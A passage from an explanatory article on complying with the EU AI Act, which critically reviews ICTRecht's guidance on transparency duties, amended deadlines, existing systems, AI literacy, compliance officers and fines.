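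The right to an explanation also applies when a person made the decision based on the AI's output, so adding a reviewer doesn't remove it. A rejected applicant would learn little from a score of four out of ten. The HR department has to know what lowered the score, and it should check whether the tool can show this before buying it.

### Chatbots

Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to build in a notice that the chatbot is an AI system. A company that develops a chatbot for its own website is also a provider. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a bot that gives health or financial advice is likely to need reminders. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count as notice, and neither does calling the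 bot an "assistant". The exception for obvious cases can cover an internal helpdesk bot for trained staff, but not one that serves the public.

ICTRecht's *Heads up! AI Act transparency obligations now in effect* gives much the same account. Its example of automated scanning gates is doubtful, because the European Commission requires a two-way exchange and mentions facial-recognition access controls as systems that do not interact with people. The post also leaves out the rule that an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates should disclose on whose behalf it is acting, as well as that it is AI.

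The factsheet adds that a bot with the power to make decisions must announce this separately. Article 50 contains no such duty, so a webshop's bot that decides on small refunds only has to be recognisable as AI. ICTRecht may have had Article 26(11) in mind. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or only help to make them, to tell those people that they are subject to a high-risk system. The European Commission allows deployers to combine this notice with the disclosure that the bot is an AI. For example, a chatbot that interviews applicants could open by telling them that it is an AI and that the employer uses it to rank candidates. The GDPR has its own information duty for fully automated decisions with significant effects, whatever the system's risk class.

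### Marks and labels

The provider must mark generated content so that software can recognise it and, as ICTRecht rightly stresses, must also make a means of detection available. The factsheet's example is Content Credentials, invisible codes that let LinkedIn show a logo with an AI image. These codes are metadata, and the European Commission accepts less robust metadata marks on their own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system. A provider that follows ICTRecht's example should probably add a watermark as well.

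Summaries must be marked as AI-generated, but spelling corrections and translations need not be. A company that builds a writing assistant on another firm's model may rely on that firm's marks, though it remains responsible if they do not meet the requirements. It can also follow the code of practice on AI-generated content, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

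ICTRecht lists four duties in Article 50, two of which apply to deployers, although it writes that only one does. Deployers must tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, such as a camera that estimates visitors' ages. They must also label deepfakes and certain texts.

ICTRecht usefully warns marketing departments that a video message from a CEO's AI avatar can be a deepfake, and so can an AI-made product photo that misrepresents the product, even if nobody meant to deceive. The factsheet describes a deepfake as an image that aims to depict the real world, which wrongly makes the maker's intention part of the test.

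ICTRecht also repeats without question the European Commission's view that a realistic depiction of a person who doesn't exist can be a deepfake. The Act's definition refers to "existing" persons, and a court might read that more strictly, but until one does, labelling is the safer choice. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI isn't a deployer and has no duty to label the advertisement.

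Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This includes an investor report on a listed company's website, but not novels or most product descriptions. No label is required if a human has reviewed the text or done the final editing and somebody bears editorial responsibility for the publication. The factsheet omits the second condition, but ICTRecht's blog post includes it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If AI rewrites the substance after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

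The factsheet also says that review removes the requirement of "markering" (marking), which readers could easily take to include the machine-readable mark. Review removes only the deployer's duty to add a visible label. It is not an exception to the provider's marking duty, and the European Commission confirms that the two duties apply side by side. An editor who has properly checked an AI-written article can publish it without a label, but the company that provides the text generator must still mark its output. A newspaper that built its own generator has both roles, so it must mark the text even when no visible label is required.

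## When do the duties apply, and how should the work be organized?

Most of these duties already apply. The last transition periods for the bans and for marking AI-generated content ended on 2 December 2026, and for most organizations only the high-risk rules are still to come. ICTRecht's older material gives earlier dates for those rules because it predates the Digital Omnibus.

### The old dates and the new ones

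ICTRecht's *AI Act Roadmap*, a timeline from 2024, shows the dates in the original Act. The European Union's amending regulation moved some of them.

| Rules | ICTRecht's roadmap (2024) | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the two new bans |
| AI literacy | February 2025 | 2 February 2025; a lighter duty since 27 July 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | 2 August 2025; models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 |
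| Transparency (Article 50) | August 2026 | 2 August 2026; providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The roadmap doesn't mention Article 50 or Annex III by name. Both had the Act's general start date of August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed only the Annex III duties in full. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the amendments do not suspend duties that already applied. A company that has heard only that "the AI Act is postponed" could be breaking the law with its chatbot today.

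The new dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late again. The Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, including an optional template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties start. Manufacturers of Annex I products have a better reason to leave some details open. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection.

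The Omnibus has also made part of the older advice on classification out of date. ICTRecht's factsheet tells manufacturers that AI can be high-risk as a "safety component" of a regulated product, but it doesn't explain the term. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift has no such purpose, but it would still be a safety component if its failure could endanger passengers, so the manufacturer has to consider the effects of a failure too. A company that classified its products before July 2026 should classify them again.

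Engelfriet does not seem to have commented on the delay under his own name in any freely available source. In the TechTarget interview, which predates the delay, he expected the Act to set the tone for later AI laws, and the article concluded that businesses should start early. That advice is now less convincing for the conformity assessment, which is hard to complete without standards, but it still holds for the inventory, which an organization already needs in order to find banned practices and undisclosed chatbots.

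### Systems already in use

According to the ICTRecht factsheet, a high-risk system already in use must comply from its first "substantial change" after 2 August 2026. The amended Article 111 has since moved that cut-off to the day the high-risk duties start, in December 2027 or August 2028. A supplier therefore does not lose the exemption for existing systems by rebuilding its CV-screening tool in October 2026.

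The exemption also covers more than systems "in use". According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, it depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market. If the provider lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without a conformity assessment. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the Act. The employer's own high-risk duties wouldn't apply to that tool either, because Article 111 exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers. An employer who wants an assessed tool will have to ask for one in the contract.

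Before the EU adopted the amendments, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay could leave some of the most sensitive applications permanently outside the Act's oversight. But under the final text, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The bans also apply to old systems. The criticism is therefore strongest for private uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

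A private system loses the exemption when its design changes significantly. ICTRecht's rule of thumb is that a change is substantial if the market would see a new product version, such as 2.0 or 3.0, rather than an improvement, such as 2.3 or 3.1. However, a recital reproduced by the legal documentation site Springlex (2024) equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), that depends on the original conformity assessment and on the change's effect on purpose or compliance, not on how the market sees the change.

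The rule of thumb and the definition will often lead to the same answer. A supplier that replaces keyword matching with a language model would probably call the result 2.0, and the replacement clearly affects accuracy and human oversight. But version 3.0 may have a new interface and the same scoring, while version 2.3 may contain a retrained model that treats older applicants differently, or a new option to use the scores for promotions. Either change in version 2.3 could end the exemption. Suppliers of online software may update it every week without any version number that customers would notice.

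Old systems never went through a conformity assessment under the Act, so their providers can't have foreseen any changes in that assessment. Read literally, the definition of substantial modification then covers every later change that affects compliance or purpose, which is much stricter than ICTRecht's rule. A tool that keeps learning from recruiters' choices is especially at risk of meeting the definition, because the Act accepts such learning only if the provider planned it in advance and included it in the assessment. A court might be more lenient, since Article 111 refers to changes in a system's *design*. The guidelines the Commission must issue on substantial modification could clarify this.

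ICTRecht's rule is a useful reminder that a new main version needs a legal check, but relying on it to skip the check for a smaller update is not safe. A provider that relies on the exemption should keep proof of the first sale and a description of the design as it stood on the cut-off date, and record what each update changes.

### AI literacy

The literacy duty covers more organizations than any other because it applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of their systems. The original Article 4 required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, slightly overstates the old duty when it describes this as a change from guaranteeing literacy to supporting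 it, because the original article already required only best efforts.

ICTRecht's *An AI Compliance Officer (AICO) within your organisation*, a post from March 2026, still states that the Act sets explicit requirements for the level of AI literacy, which is out of date. Its practical advice is less dated: most staff need only basic knowledge, while IT administrators, lawyers and developers often need more.

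The amended article still requires organizations to consider what their people already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. According to Houthoff's *Artificial Intelligence Act update* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority also rejects a single solution for everyone and recommends a long-term approach. For recruiters, an hour on how their screening tool makes mistakes is probably more useful than a general lecture on neural networks.

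Employers should still provide some training under the lighter duty. From December 2027, anyone who supervises a high-risk system under Article 26 must be competent to do so, and the Omnibus did not relax that requirement.

### Who should run the program?

Engelfriet told TechTarget that an AI compliance officer can help an organization build AI systems or fit them into its work. He saw "a lot of people struggling", including some who worked from earlier drafts of the Act. Many of his students came from data, privacy and risk departments, and he approved of their wish to move into AI because "AI compliance is more than data protection".

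The article gives no examples of the difference, but two can illustrate it. AI that controls a lift's doors may process no personal data, in which case the GDPR doesn't apply, but the system can still be high-risk under the AI Act. When an employer uses AI to score CVs, both laws apply. A privacy officer can judge whether the employer may use the CVs, but may not know how to check whether the scores are accurate or whether the supplier tested the tool on people similar to the employer's applicants.

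The Act doesn't require anyone to appoint an AI compliance officer. ICTRecht accepts that not every organization needs one, and suggests that somebody with the right expertise could combine the role with another job. The obvious candidate is the data protection officer, but the firm's post doesn't mention that Article 38 of the GDPR prohibits giving that officer tasks that create a conflict of interest. A data protection officer who also decides how the company uses AI would have to supervise their own decisions. A smaller company can avoid this by having the officer advise and a manager decide.

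ICTRecht's own material shows why Engelfriet's warning about drafts matters. The firm's cheat sheet gives 1.5% of worldwide turnover as the maximum fine for giving a supervisor false information. That figure comes from the political agreement of December 2023, and the adopted Act lowered it to 1%. The text that the EU adopted in 2024 has also been out of date since July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text and is a convenient working copy.

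Engelfriet advises organizations to adapt the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI to their own situation but doesn't explain how. For example, an employer that buys a screening tool could send the questions on robustness and training data to the supplier, give those on oversight and fairness to HR, and add its own, such as whether the tool's ranking disadvantages people who return from parental leave. Completing the list doesn't prove compliance with the Act, which needs to be checked separately.

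### The order of the work

No freely available text signed by Engelfriet seems to set out the steps in order. The sequence below is reconstructed from ICTRecht's unsigned post, with the third step added.

1. Make an inventory of AI systems, and stop any banned practice at once.
2. Classify the systems by risk and record the result in a register.
3. Decide for each system whether the organization is provider or deployer.
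4. Train staff according to their jobs.
5. Draw up a roadmap with deadlines and people responsible for them.
6. Carry out the impact assessments and turn the results into policy.
7. Put controls in place, report on them periodically, and adjust them when the law changes.

ICTRecht's post goes straight from risk to training without a step for identifying the organization's role, which determines most of the work that follows. It also leaves policy on tools such as ChatGPT until after the impact assessments. That is too late for many employers, because staff may already be using ChatGPT, and an HR department that uses it to screen CVs can turn the employer into a provider. A one-page interim rule that names someone to ask about new uses should come at the start.

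The roadmap should begin with Article 50, because its duties already apply, and then work toward December 2027. The Omnibus allows all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems to set up their quality management in a simplified form, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises.

### The CAICO course

ICTRecht trains people for the officer's role in its CAICO course. Participants follow webinars and do exercises at home, attend three practice days in Amsterdam and take an exam. ICTRecht says they learn to analyse AI problems and turn legal rules and ethical questions into concrete plans. They need no prior knowledge or training. The course costs €3,700, including books but excluding VAT, and more than 1,400 people have completed it. The firm says an independent foundation, CCLTE, developed the content and learning objectives with experts from the field.

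The Act doesn't require this certificate or any other. Three practice days may be enough to learn how to coordinate the work and spot a high-risk use, but hardly enough for a lawyer to learn how to test a model. Utrecht University uses the qualification sensibly. According to its *AI Compliance* page, certified officers in the faculties determine the risks of AI tools and bring in other expertise for the decision. They also review algorithms outside the Act that could seriously affect education or human rights. The university's use of the certificate is independent evidence that employers value it, but doesn't show that certified officers make better decisions.

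ICTRecht has a clear commercial interest here, since it sells AI inventories as well as the course and supplies compliance officers on secondment or remotely. An organization with a few low-risk tools can probably manage with an existing employee who has time for the work and the current text of the Act.

### How prepared are Dutch organizations?

Good survey evidence on this seems scarce. The consultancy Highberg surveyed public and private organizations in the Netherlands in early 2025 for its *Benchmark AI Act 2025* (2025). Respondents reported many questions about what the Act meant for them and how to implement it, including when something counts as AI. This fits Engelfriet's remark about people struggling, and the dispute over the definition shows that the confusion isn't simply due to a lack of effort. But Highberg also advises organizations on such matters, and it conducted the survey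 more than a year before the Omnibus, so the results can't establish how many Dutch firms are on course for December 2027.

### Supervision and fines

Under the Dutch proposal, existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors. The ICTRecht factsheet names the AFM for financial markets and the IGJ for health care, among others. The data protection authority would cover areas without a sectoral regulator, probably including most employers' recruitment tools. Supervisors can enter premises, demand confidential information, and order a company to change a system or take it off the market.

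The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also makes the Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the model's developer. OpenAI would therefore answer to the AI Office for ChatGPT, while a Dutch employer that uses it would answer to a Dutch authority.

The maximum fines are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties. The higher amount is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extends the lower limit to small mid-caps, but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million for breaching a high-risk duty, but still risks up to €35 million for a banned practice. The Act sets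 no specific maximum for neglecting AI literacy, so any penalty for an ordinary employer will depend on Dutch law.
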